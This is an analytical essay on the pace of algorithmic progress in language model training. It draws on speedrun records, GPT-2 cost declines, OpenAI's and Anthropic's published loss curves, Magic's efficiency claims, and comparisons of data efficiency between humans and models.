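Contestants were largely catching up with existing methods, which is why their gain of 31x in 22 months, or 6.5x a year, looks much faster than the usual estimates. METR found that methods imported directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing methods 3.0x, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6x. The starting point was close to a 2019 design, so *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 and gets 1.6x a year.

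The contest is good evidence that thousands of hours of ordinary engineering can add up to a large gain. It had reached a 33x speedup in 82 steps when METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human effort, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At that rate, the full speedup took around 5,600 hours, or about three person-years. Byrnes could reasonably cite this as an example of a few people quickly making a small system efficient, though they had years of published research to draw on.

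AI can also do some of this work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest limited to optimizers and related settings. Over about 10,000 training runs, the agents cut the training steps in the best result from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% reduction.

The log is imperfect evidence about step sizes because one idea can produce several records, as Muon did, and a single record can combine several ideas. The rules also fix the data and limit the model's size, so contestants have little room to try a radically different way of learning.

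It's also uncertain how many of the gains would carry over to a frontier model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger in the smaller model. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a model trained with nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 a year.

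In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests one way to divide up the total:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes offers these guesses only to show that the fall in cost doesn't require rapid progress in the learning algorithm. The hardware figure might be too low, since *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at around 10x by 2024 alone. If hardware accounts for 6x to 10x, everything else accounts for 60x to 100x, or 1.8x to 1.9x a year.

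Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm for LLMs in general, leaving aside the transformer itself, has become less than 10x more efficient since 2018, or about 1.3x a year. The estimate includes up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2x for changes they missed. Byrnes puts better data, methods that let models handle longer texts, and engineering that gets more out of a given chip in separate categories. The chip engineering will eventually stop producing gains because no chip can be more than 100% busy.

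Amodei describes progress at Anthropic very differently. He wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, usually around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x, and occasionally around 10x. Byrnes thinks this must include some double counting. If a company buys more chips and its engineers then work out how to use them fully, Amodei might count that work as algorithmic progress, while an outsider has already counted it as extra compute. But Byrnes acknowledges that, unlike Amodei, he has no experience training LLMs.

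Commenters persuaded Byrnes to change several figures. An earlier version of the post put the gain from the core algorithm at only 3x to 5x beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. One commenter replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and that Muon alone was worth about 2x. A co-author of the study answered that they had deliberately left out Muon and other recent methods because the study only covered work up to the first half of 2023.

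The same commenter, however, pointed out that Byrnes's estimate for hardware use was too high. Byrnes had allowed for a gain of up to 20x from engineering that makes better use of chips. Published figures for large training runs show chips working at 30% of their maximum speed in 2019 and at 38% to 55% in runs from 2022 to 2024, a gain of less than 2x. Byrnes accepted that engineers have to work hard just to keep this percentage from falling as clusters grow.

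Other objections remain open. One commenter argued that experiments at such small scales could easily miss large gains. Another thought that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency improvement, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one trained without it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models gave the same benefit as about 10x more pretraining compute, although those models cost more to run. Counting that move would add another large step to the list.

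### A few large steps, with many small ones between them

Efficiency seems to have improved both gradually and in jumps. Most of the gains in the speedrun and the ablations are well under 2x. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the long-run gain to two changes, one far larger than the other.

Whether the transformer was a discontinuity depends on how fast efficiency was otherwise improving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved efficiency about 77x in the training runs of 2017. If efficiency otherwise grew 2.7x a year, as Ho and colleagues' fitted trend suggests, 77x equals about four years of progress, though that trend already includes gains from the transformer. At Byrnes's figure of 1.3x a year for the core algorithm, 77x equals nearly 17 years. The 77x is an extrapolation, and developers didn't all switch to the transformer at once, but the estimate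 makes a large jump within language models more plausible than the average rates alone do.

Commenters on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* disagreed about what this history implies. One thought AI systems doing research without more chips would progress slowly, because most known improvements are small and the two large ones owed their value to growing compute. Another replied that if two changes had contributed so much, nobody could predict how much a third would contribute.

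Two events are too few to estimate how often such changes occur. If they arrive at random, two in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 suggest one every five or six years, but the 95% interval runs from one every 18 months to one every 45 years.

The more awkward result for the gradual view is that progress toward a fixed target, such as matching top human experts, seems slower than 3x a year. The formula for how long a 1,000x gap takes to close depends on the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach such a target. The transformer's growing lead over LSTMs doesn't reduce the compute a transformer needs. Only new ideas or better data can do that, and the experiments suggest that their contribution has been below 3x a year.

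| Basis for the rate | Yearly gain | Years to close a 1,000x gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipes alone, 2019–2025 | 1.24x | 32 |
| Byrnes's estimate for the core algorithm since 2018 | 1.3x | 26 |
| Recipes and data together, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 15 |
| Speedrun gains, spread over 2019–2026 | 1.6x | 15 |
| Speedrun gains plus better data and better use of it | 2.2x | 9 |

At 3x a year, the wait was about six years. The slower rates leave more time for a jump to happen before small improvements close the gap, though they don't make one more likely in any given year. But these rates come from small models, mostly before AI systems did much of the research, so they could be far too low for the leading companies in 2026.

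### What small runs can't reveal

An improvement's value in a small run may not predict its value in a large one well, because some methods lose their advantage as compute grows. Forethought cites a study showing that data filtering helps when compute is scarce but makes results worse once there is enough of it.

Other methods are worse at small scales but far better at large ones. Suppose a new method has the exponents from the worked example, so its multiplier doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If it needs four times as much compute as the standard method at 10^17 FLOP, it would break even at 10^19, the largest scale in the experiment on recipes and data, and reach a multiplier of 32 at 10^24. A researcher who tested it only at 10^17 would probably abandon it.

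In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports research suggesting that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and confirm. That favours the companies with the largest clusters, as Greenblatt's account predicts. Forethought adds that such improvements get harder to overlook as training runs grow. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built first version might beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x, and its inventors would still notice the improvement.

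These experiments also can't estimate the value of Byrnes's proposed algorithm, even though it should need little compute and so should work in small runs. Researchers can remove a component only from a system that already has it, and every system they tested learns by predicting text rather than by using Byrnes's algorithm.

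## Training-loss records published by AI companies

Even the largest controlled experiments are far smaller than the leading companies' training runs, and until late 2026 those companies kept their pretraining results secret. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity since GPT-3.5. It covers 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had held back from training.

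GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss then barely changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and later in 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of perplexity, GPT-4's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's were as uncertain as a choice among 2.1.

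*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line, which starts in 2022, and by about 0.156 a year, or seven times faster, on the second, which starts in February 2026. The sevenfold figure isn't very firm, because the second line covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times.

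### Why loss should fall more slowly over time

In the scaling law L = E + A/C^α, extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor, L − E. If effective compute grows by the same factor, G, every year, that part shrinks by a constant percentage. The yearly fall therefore gets smaller as the loss approaches the floor:

yearly fall in loss ≈ (L − E) × α × ln(G)

For the fall to become seven times steeper, effective compute must have started growing much faster, or the exponent α must have risen. A rise in α can't explain much of the change, because switching from LSTMs to transformers raised it by only about a third in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

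The formula can also convert OpenAI's losses into growth rates of effective compute, but this requires E and α, which outsiders don't know. The table therefore assumes a floor (E) of 0.3 and tries three exponents (α), using a typical loss of 0.90 for the years before 2026 and 0.83 for 2026.

| Assumed exponent α | Growth in effective compute before 2026 | Growth from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
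| 0.05 | 2.1x a year | 360x a year |
| 0.10 | 1.4x a year | 19x a year |
| 0.15 | 1.3x a year | 7x a year |

The compute used in frontier runs has grown about 5x a year, so if algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute should normally grow about 15x a year. With an exponent of 0.10, the steep line is close to that rate, but the flat line implies that OpenAI's base models gained only 1.4x a year in effective compute during the biggest investment boom in the field's history. With an exponent of 0.05, the steep line implies that effective compute grew far faster than normal in 2026.

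### Two years of research arriving together

OpenAI's flat years have a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of unremarkable improvements at once, and then ran a few larger training runs on chips it already had. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for those larger runs if they overlapped.

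gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. OpenAI has said something similar about GPT-6 Astra, which it introduced as the product of "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas.

If gw is right, a steep fall in published loss can come from steady research. OpenAI would have made the improvements one by one, while outsiders saw nothing until it trained a model that used them all. The delay still affects how much warning people get. This also means a company with spare chips could turn a backlog of ideas into much stronger models in about half a year.

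GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had a loss of about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same. OpenAI could therefore already reach that loss during the flat years by training a very large model. If GPT-5.5 needed much less compute than GPT-4.5, part of the 2026 improvement is a real gain in efficiency. If it needed as much, OpenAI had only returned to its 2025 level. People outside OpenAI can't tell which is true without the compute figures.

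### Better algorithms, better data and AI researchers

A single new algorithm could also cause a sharp break in loss, and this explanation would most support the case for sudden jumps. The loss record can't rule it out. But a one-off discovery should lower the loss once and leave the later rate of improvement about the same, unless its advantage grows with scale. OpenAI's loss kept falling across several models in 2026, which looks more like the result of a series of improvements, larger training runs, or a method that OpenAI scaled up in stages.

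Better data is a strong candidate because the test consists entirely of code. A company can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more and better code, even if the model learns no more efficiently in general. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the choice of how much code to include as an example of the "fairly boring work" that may produce future gains.

Researchers disagree about how much data can improve frontier models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the experiment on datasets and model recipes from different years. It also gives another reason why careful filtering may help large models less. A company that keeps only the best text has to train on it dozens of times, which hurts performance. Companies now train some models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so they need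 a lot of text. If AI-written text can't extend the supply, Patel and Han expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall. Gains from data would then come quickly at first and slow down later, with no single jump.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, if taken at face value, means AI already accelerates that work much more than he had expected. Work on data may be especially easy to automate. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different mixtures and keeping whichever works best. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Many discoveries close together would fit neither side's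 prediction very well, because progress would be extremely fast but wouldn't depend on one missing idea.

AI assistance is a weak explanation for the start of the break. If Spud appeared around March 2026 after a training run of three or four months, its designers must have settled most of the details in 2025, when AI systems were less useful for research. AI assistance could more easily explain why loss kept falling later in 2026.

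A similar doubt applies to the capability scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still being updated in late 2026, looks at each company separately and finds that each one's rate of improvement rose once, by about 2x. OpenAI's rose in 2024, when coding agents were too poor to be the cause, and Anthropic's rose in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it moved to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI already had, and not because of AI-assisted research, which people had credited. If so, a method spread from one company to another, and there was no general acceleration.

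### Could the break be a measurement error?

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's record may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total uncertainty would be spread over fewer tokens.

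An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real progress between 2023 and 2024, making the flat years look flatter than they were. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in loss two years later unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who also studies trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. A small sample of one company's code might happen to suit some models, for example because it uses a programming style that became common in later training data. A chart of loss against release date can also make progress look more sudden than it was, for example if a company finishes three models over 18 months and releases them within six months.

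Measurement problems could therefore explain part of the difference between the two lines. They are less likely to explain all of it, because another company's record also bends in 2026.

### Anthropic's record

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. It runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and clearly higher capability scores than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of different companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data.

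METR added Anthropic's figures to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

The company that never stalled had no backlog to release, and its curve bends less than OpenAI's, as one would expect if a stall had exaggerated OpenAI's break. But its curve still bends, so OpenAI's troubles probably don't fully explain the change. Two companies that speed up in the same year might both be using better chips, similar published ideas or more capable AI assistants. A single secret discovery could have caused both speedups only if it leaked or both companies made it at about the same time.

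The other disclosure that day may be better evidence about efficiency than the loss curve. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a weaker model from 2025, and at most a tenth of the 1–3×10^27 FLOP that the trend in frontier runs would suggest for 2026.

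For these models, the gap to the brain looks smaller. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the central estimate for a human lifetime, while the trend gave 1,000 to 3,000 times. At 3x a year, a 100x gap would close in 4.2 years and a 1,000x gap in 6.3. The 10^26 FLOP figure covers a single training run and leaves out experiments, failed attempts and any larger model whose outputs Anthropic used for training.

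### Why capability scores show no break

Capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score, show no acceleration, although one might expect it if prediction had really started improving seven times faster. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. METR's own index also shows no change in trend in early 2026.

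Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. A model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and on how much it gains from writing more tokens before it answers. In the years when loss hardly moved, scores rose because OpenAI's reasoning models kept getting better at using long stretches of reasoning. In 2026, more of the improvement came from better text prediction. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

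The hypothesis explains why the two measures can disagree, but it doesn't by itself explain why the total stayed so steady. If prediction contributed much more in 2026, the other source must have contributed less at about the same time. That might be a coincidence, or a company might move chips and staff to pretraining whenever reinforcement learning starts to give poorer returns, and vice versa. A simpler possibility is that a lower loss on OpenAI's code does little to raise scores on the benchmarks in the index.

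In each of these cases, a sharp change in one part of training did not lead to a sharp change in overall ability. This supports Greenblatt's expectation that developers will absorb new methods into a mixture of other improvements. It is weak evidence about Byrnes's algorithm, which would have to replace that mixture.

### Magic's fiftyfold gain

Neither loss record includes training compute, so neither measures efficiency directly. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) measures it at least approximately. Magic, a small company that wants to automate software engineering and AI research, says its training method matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. A training run that matched the DeepSeek model would cost about $500,000 and use half as much compute as GPT-3.

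To make the comparison, Magic first trained models of several sizes with its current method, using from about 10^21 to 1.6×10^24 FLOP. It tested them on text they hadn't seen, including private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. It measured loss in bits per byte, the model's uncertainty per byte of text, so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't affect the results. On private code, loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 across four runs. Each run used roughly ten times more compute than the one before, and the improvements got smaller, as a scaling law predicts.

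Magic then fitted a curve to these scores, tested the rival models on the same text, and read off how much compute its own method would need to match each of them. Finally, it divided the rival's training compute by that figure. For the rival's compute it used the standard approximation of 6 × N × D, counting only the parameters that are active for each token:

6 × 48.9 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7×10^24 FLOP

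| Rival base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7×10^24 | 48x | 45x | 127x |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6×10^24 | 47x | 35x | 15x |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0×10^24 | 31x | 41x | 58x |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6×10^24 | 29x | 24x | 72x |

The comparison is careful. Magic removed test documents that closely resembled its own training data but couldn't do the same for its rivals, so any test documents in their training data would favour them. It also obtained the 48x figure for code from a model it had trained, without extrapolating. That training run used 1.6×10^23 FLOP, and the model scored 0.202 on private code, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

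The 50x figure probably overstates the improvement in learning itself. Magic chose its training data to make the model good at code and AI research, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, which a general-purpose model has to spend some of its training on. DeepSeek also trained V4 Pro on about 675 tokens for each active parameter, compared with roughly 20 under the Chinchilla rule. This deliberately uses training compute inefficiently to make the finished model cheaper to run. Magic doesn't give the size of its own models or the number of tokens it used, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 50x comes from using a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

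Some methods are more efficient than the rivals. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times more efficient than Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times more efficient. It couldn't test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT.

Models with similar losses also differed in ability. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that had equalled DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on code solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%. Magic's largest model, with ten times more pretraining compute, solved 72%. The test was unfair to Magic, since its rivals had presumably done far more reinforcement learning. That largest model took 1.6×10^24 FLOP, close to the central estimate for a human brain over a lifetime. But Magic still has to train it to carry out long tasks and go on learning after release, so using as little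 compute as a brain is evidently not enough for brain-level efficiency.

### One insight or tens of changes

Magic started with a few big bets, but attributes its progress to tens of changes in model design, optimizer, training objective and data, whose gains multiplied. It gives efficiency figures for four generations of its method. The second of its three steps improved efficiency 11x and the third 24x:

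1.9 × 11 × 24 ≈ 500

The first step, from late 2024 to early 2026, was worth 1.9x. Magic completed the 24x step between July and September 2026. If 30 equal changes had produced the whole 500x, each would have been worth about 1.23x, similar to the improvements in the ablations. But Magic doesn't list the individual gains, and 29 changes of 1.1x plus one of about 32x would give the same total.

Part of the 500x gain also came from catching up. According to Magic's figures, its late-2024 method was 24 times less efficient than Nemotron's, the best open method it tested, so Magic improved on that method by only about 21x.

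Magic's research process supports the view that small steps can add up quickly. For each proposed change, its researchers train three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and they keep the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at large scale. They found that many tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun don't help big models, and that some standard features of LLMs can be removed without harm. A 24x gain in two months would look like a sudden jump to anyone who saw only the finished models, even if no single change gave more than 2x.

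Magic's result also weakens one argument for gradual progress. Christiano expects the leading projects in a well-funded field to have taken the easy gains already. If a small team can beat several large companies' published methods by even 10x, many gains were still available, although the most secretive companies may have found them first.

### The figures that would settle it

Raschka asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would show whether loss fell because OpenAI used more compute or because it used compute more efficiently. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, wants companies to publish their measurements of algorithmic progress, and guesses that they take these measurements every few months. Frequent comparisons between the newest method and a recent one make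 it much less likely that a growing lead over a very old method is mistaken for new progress.

Each explanation of the 2026 break would leave a different pattern behind, and a company could test each with figures it probably has.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect in 2027 | Figures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs and a backlog of research | Loss falls more slowly once the backlog is gone | Training compute and completion date for each model |
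| One large discovery | A single step, unless its value grows with scale | Old and new methods trained with equal compute at several scales |
| Many small improvements | A continued fall with no dominant step | A dated list of changes and their multipliers |
| Better data | Larger gains on code than on other text | One method trained on each year's data |
| AI-assisted research | A pace that rises as AI does more of the work | The share of successful changes that AI systems found |
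| Measurement error | A weaker break on other tests | Bits per byte on several large test sets |

Pachocki's forecast provides a cruder test that needs only the loss. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would get there in five or six months at the 2026 rate. Loss fell by 0.23 in the roughly four years between GPT-3.5 and the 0.76 model, or just under 0.06 a year. At that rate, the same improvement would take 12 to 17 months, which would suggest that 2026 was mostly a year of catching up. If OpenAI gets there in five or six months, that would suggest the higher pace is real, but it could still come from bigger runs, many small improvements or one very good idea.

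## Whether learning from less data has improved too

A person reaches adulthood after hearing or reading a few hundred million words, while companies train frontier models on trillions. Loss curves and compute multipliers don't measure how much text a model needs, so models could take much less compute to train without getting any closer to learning from as little text as a person does.

Training compute is usually approximated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can save compute by reducing either one, but only reducing D improves sample efficiency. Mixture-of-experts designs use fewer parameters per token without reducing the number of tokens. The Chinchilla correction increased the amount of text used as compute grows. With ten times the compute, a developer following the older rule would use 1.9 times as much text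 (10^0.27), while one following the new rule would use about 3.2 times as much (10^0.5).

Gains from better data are harder to classify. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model recipes between 2019 and 2025. A model learns more from each token of well-chosen text, but someone first has to collect far more text to choose from.

### Two hundred million words

Dwarkesh Patel, who ran that experiment with Han, set out the human comparison in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by the age of 18 is

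2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to about a million times as much data as a person learns from. DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times as much as a person.

But people also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. An essay posted on LessWrong the same month estimates that a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4×10^15 bits by age 12. At roughly 4 bits per token, 33 trillion tokens hold only 1.3×10^14 bits. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on which data one counts.

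| What counts as a person's data | Person's total | DeepSeek V4 Pro's data compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Words, to adulthood | 200 million words | 165,000x as much |
| Words and senses, in Patel's estimate | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Roughly 100x to 3,000x as much |
| Raw signals from the eyes, to age 12 | 2.4×10^15 bits | One eighteenth as much |

The raw count is the least useful of these. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and neural networks differ, points out that most sensory input is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Attempts to measure the real information in an image or a sound usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

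Patel and Byrnes add that people born blind or deaf are about as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people and recalls, without having checked, that sight and hearing supply over 99.5% of the brain's sensory data. If that is right, a deafblind child learns from roughly a tenth of the information in DeepSeek's training text. Rich sensory input may help people learn, but it can't be why they are so much more sample-efficient than AI models.

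### How much prior knowledge explains

Patel doubts that AI has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks AI has improved mainly because companies train it on more and better data. In this view, reinforcement learning is largely a way to produce data. A model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so companies also pay experts to demonstrate each skill. Patel cites job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

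Open models now catch up in about four months, which Patel also takes as evidence that data is important. A follower can copy data by querying a rival's model, but not its training tricks. The quick catch-up is weaker evidence, because followers can also learn from published research.

The LessWrong essay argues that such comparisons are between an educated person and an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years or more learning how objects move and how people behave. In a 2018 experiment the essay describes, researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or enemies. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20.

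The essay also argues that AI systems can learn quickly under fairer conditions. A trained LLM can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. But on *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for the human benchmark.

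Prior knowledge doesn't fully explain why people need less data than LLMs. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs large amounts of new data for each skill. The LLM in the essay's example learns only within its context window, while Patel is describing training that changes a model's parameters. LLMs remain far behind people at that second kind of learning.

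Evolution could also have supplied some prior knowledge. Patel thinks it more likely found good settings and objectives for the brain's learning process, because the genome is too small to hold a trained model.

### Would a bigger model be enough?

The brain may also need less data because it is so large. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has over 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters. The Chinchilla scaling law, which adds a term for model size (A/N^α) to one for data (B/D^β), gives an estimate of how much the extra size could help.

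When a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the size term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. The developer could then use less data until the data term alone was as large as the two terms had been together, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Chinchilla's published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. Patel puts it at roughly 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

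Patel's calculation assumes an optimal split between model size and training data, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 34 times more tokens per active parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so it would gain more from being larger. For that model, the same law gives a saving by a factor of about 60, which is large but far smaller than 165,000.

Even these factors may be too high. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the Chinchilla law fits poorly when text is scarce. In that law, the penalty for having little data is the same for every model, but in their experiments it grew with model size.

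### Byrnes's rejoinder

Byrnes replied to the LessWrong essay that nobody can build a self-driving car even under the terms the essay considers fair. Under those terms, an AI would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes says no known general learning algorithm would produce a competent driver this way, and that if one existed, companies would have used it instead of collecting so much driving data.

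The essay's author estimated a 60% chance or so that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That version would need over a thousand times more memory than the computer in a Tesla. The two disagree about how an experiment that nobody has run would turn out. The author accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

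Byrnes also objects to counting repetition as sample efficiency. A program that replays old games, or trains on the same text many times, gets more from limited data by doing extra work. People can also go over things in their heads, but they mostly aren't taking in anything new while they do. Byrnes therefore considers these methods useful in practice but irrelevant to comparing brains with AI.

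Another part of the reply matters more for the question of a sudden jump. Byrnes bases his low estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do, not on sample efficiency. Explaining away the data gap would remove one reason to look for a better algorithm, but it wouldn't undermine his estimate.

### Training on a fixed amount of text

A more direct approach is to fix the amount of text and see how much better a model can get. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the text to 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel's typical adult has encountered, but set no limit on computation.

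With the standard method, they could lower the loss by repeating the text or enlarging the model, but only up to a point. After that, the models began to memorise their training text and got worse at predicting new text. Two old remedies helped:

- Weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters during training, makes memorising harder. For the largest models, the best setting was 30 times the usual one. This made training 2.29 times more data-efficient, meaning that the standard method would have needed 2.29 times as much text to do as well.
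- Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Adding it raised the gain to 5.17x.

Both figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the 5.17x also assumes infinitely many of them. The best system that Kim and colleagues actually trained, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved 3.75x. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as their rule for choosing settings implies, the compute was

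6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3×10^20 FLOP

That is about 370 times what a single pass with a 300-million-parameter model would take. Running five models also takes more compute than running one, but distillation can reduce this. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on the outputs of an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Contestants in Q Labs' public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), have since reported larger gains. They get 100 million tokens and practically unlimited compute, and within a few weeks they reached 10x data efficiency using an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. Mandal, Berman and colleagues then combined three more techniques in *q0* (2026). They saved many versions of a model during one training run, trained each version partly to imitate the one before, and learned how much weight to give each one's predictions.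 This raised data efficiency to 12x with 256 passes over the text and 12.9x with 960.

The last step used nearly four times as much training for a gain of about 7%. At 960 passes, the models processed 96 billion tokens of mostly repeated text, 74 times as many as a single pass over 12.9 times as much text would require. The contest's multipliers use a different baseline from Kim and colleagues', so 12.9x doesn't mean that the record more than doubled between 2025 and 2026.

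Single ideas have produced smaller gains. Xu and colleagues also trained their models to predict text with some of the earlier words hidden, which improved data efficiency by about 1.3x. In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026), a model that passes its signals through the same layers twice needed 1.7 times fewer tokens to match an ordinary one.

| Method | Text used (tokens) | Data multiplier | Computation |
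|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding some input words | 200–400 million | 1.3x | Two passes through the model per training step instead of one |
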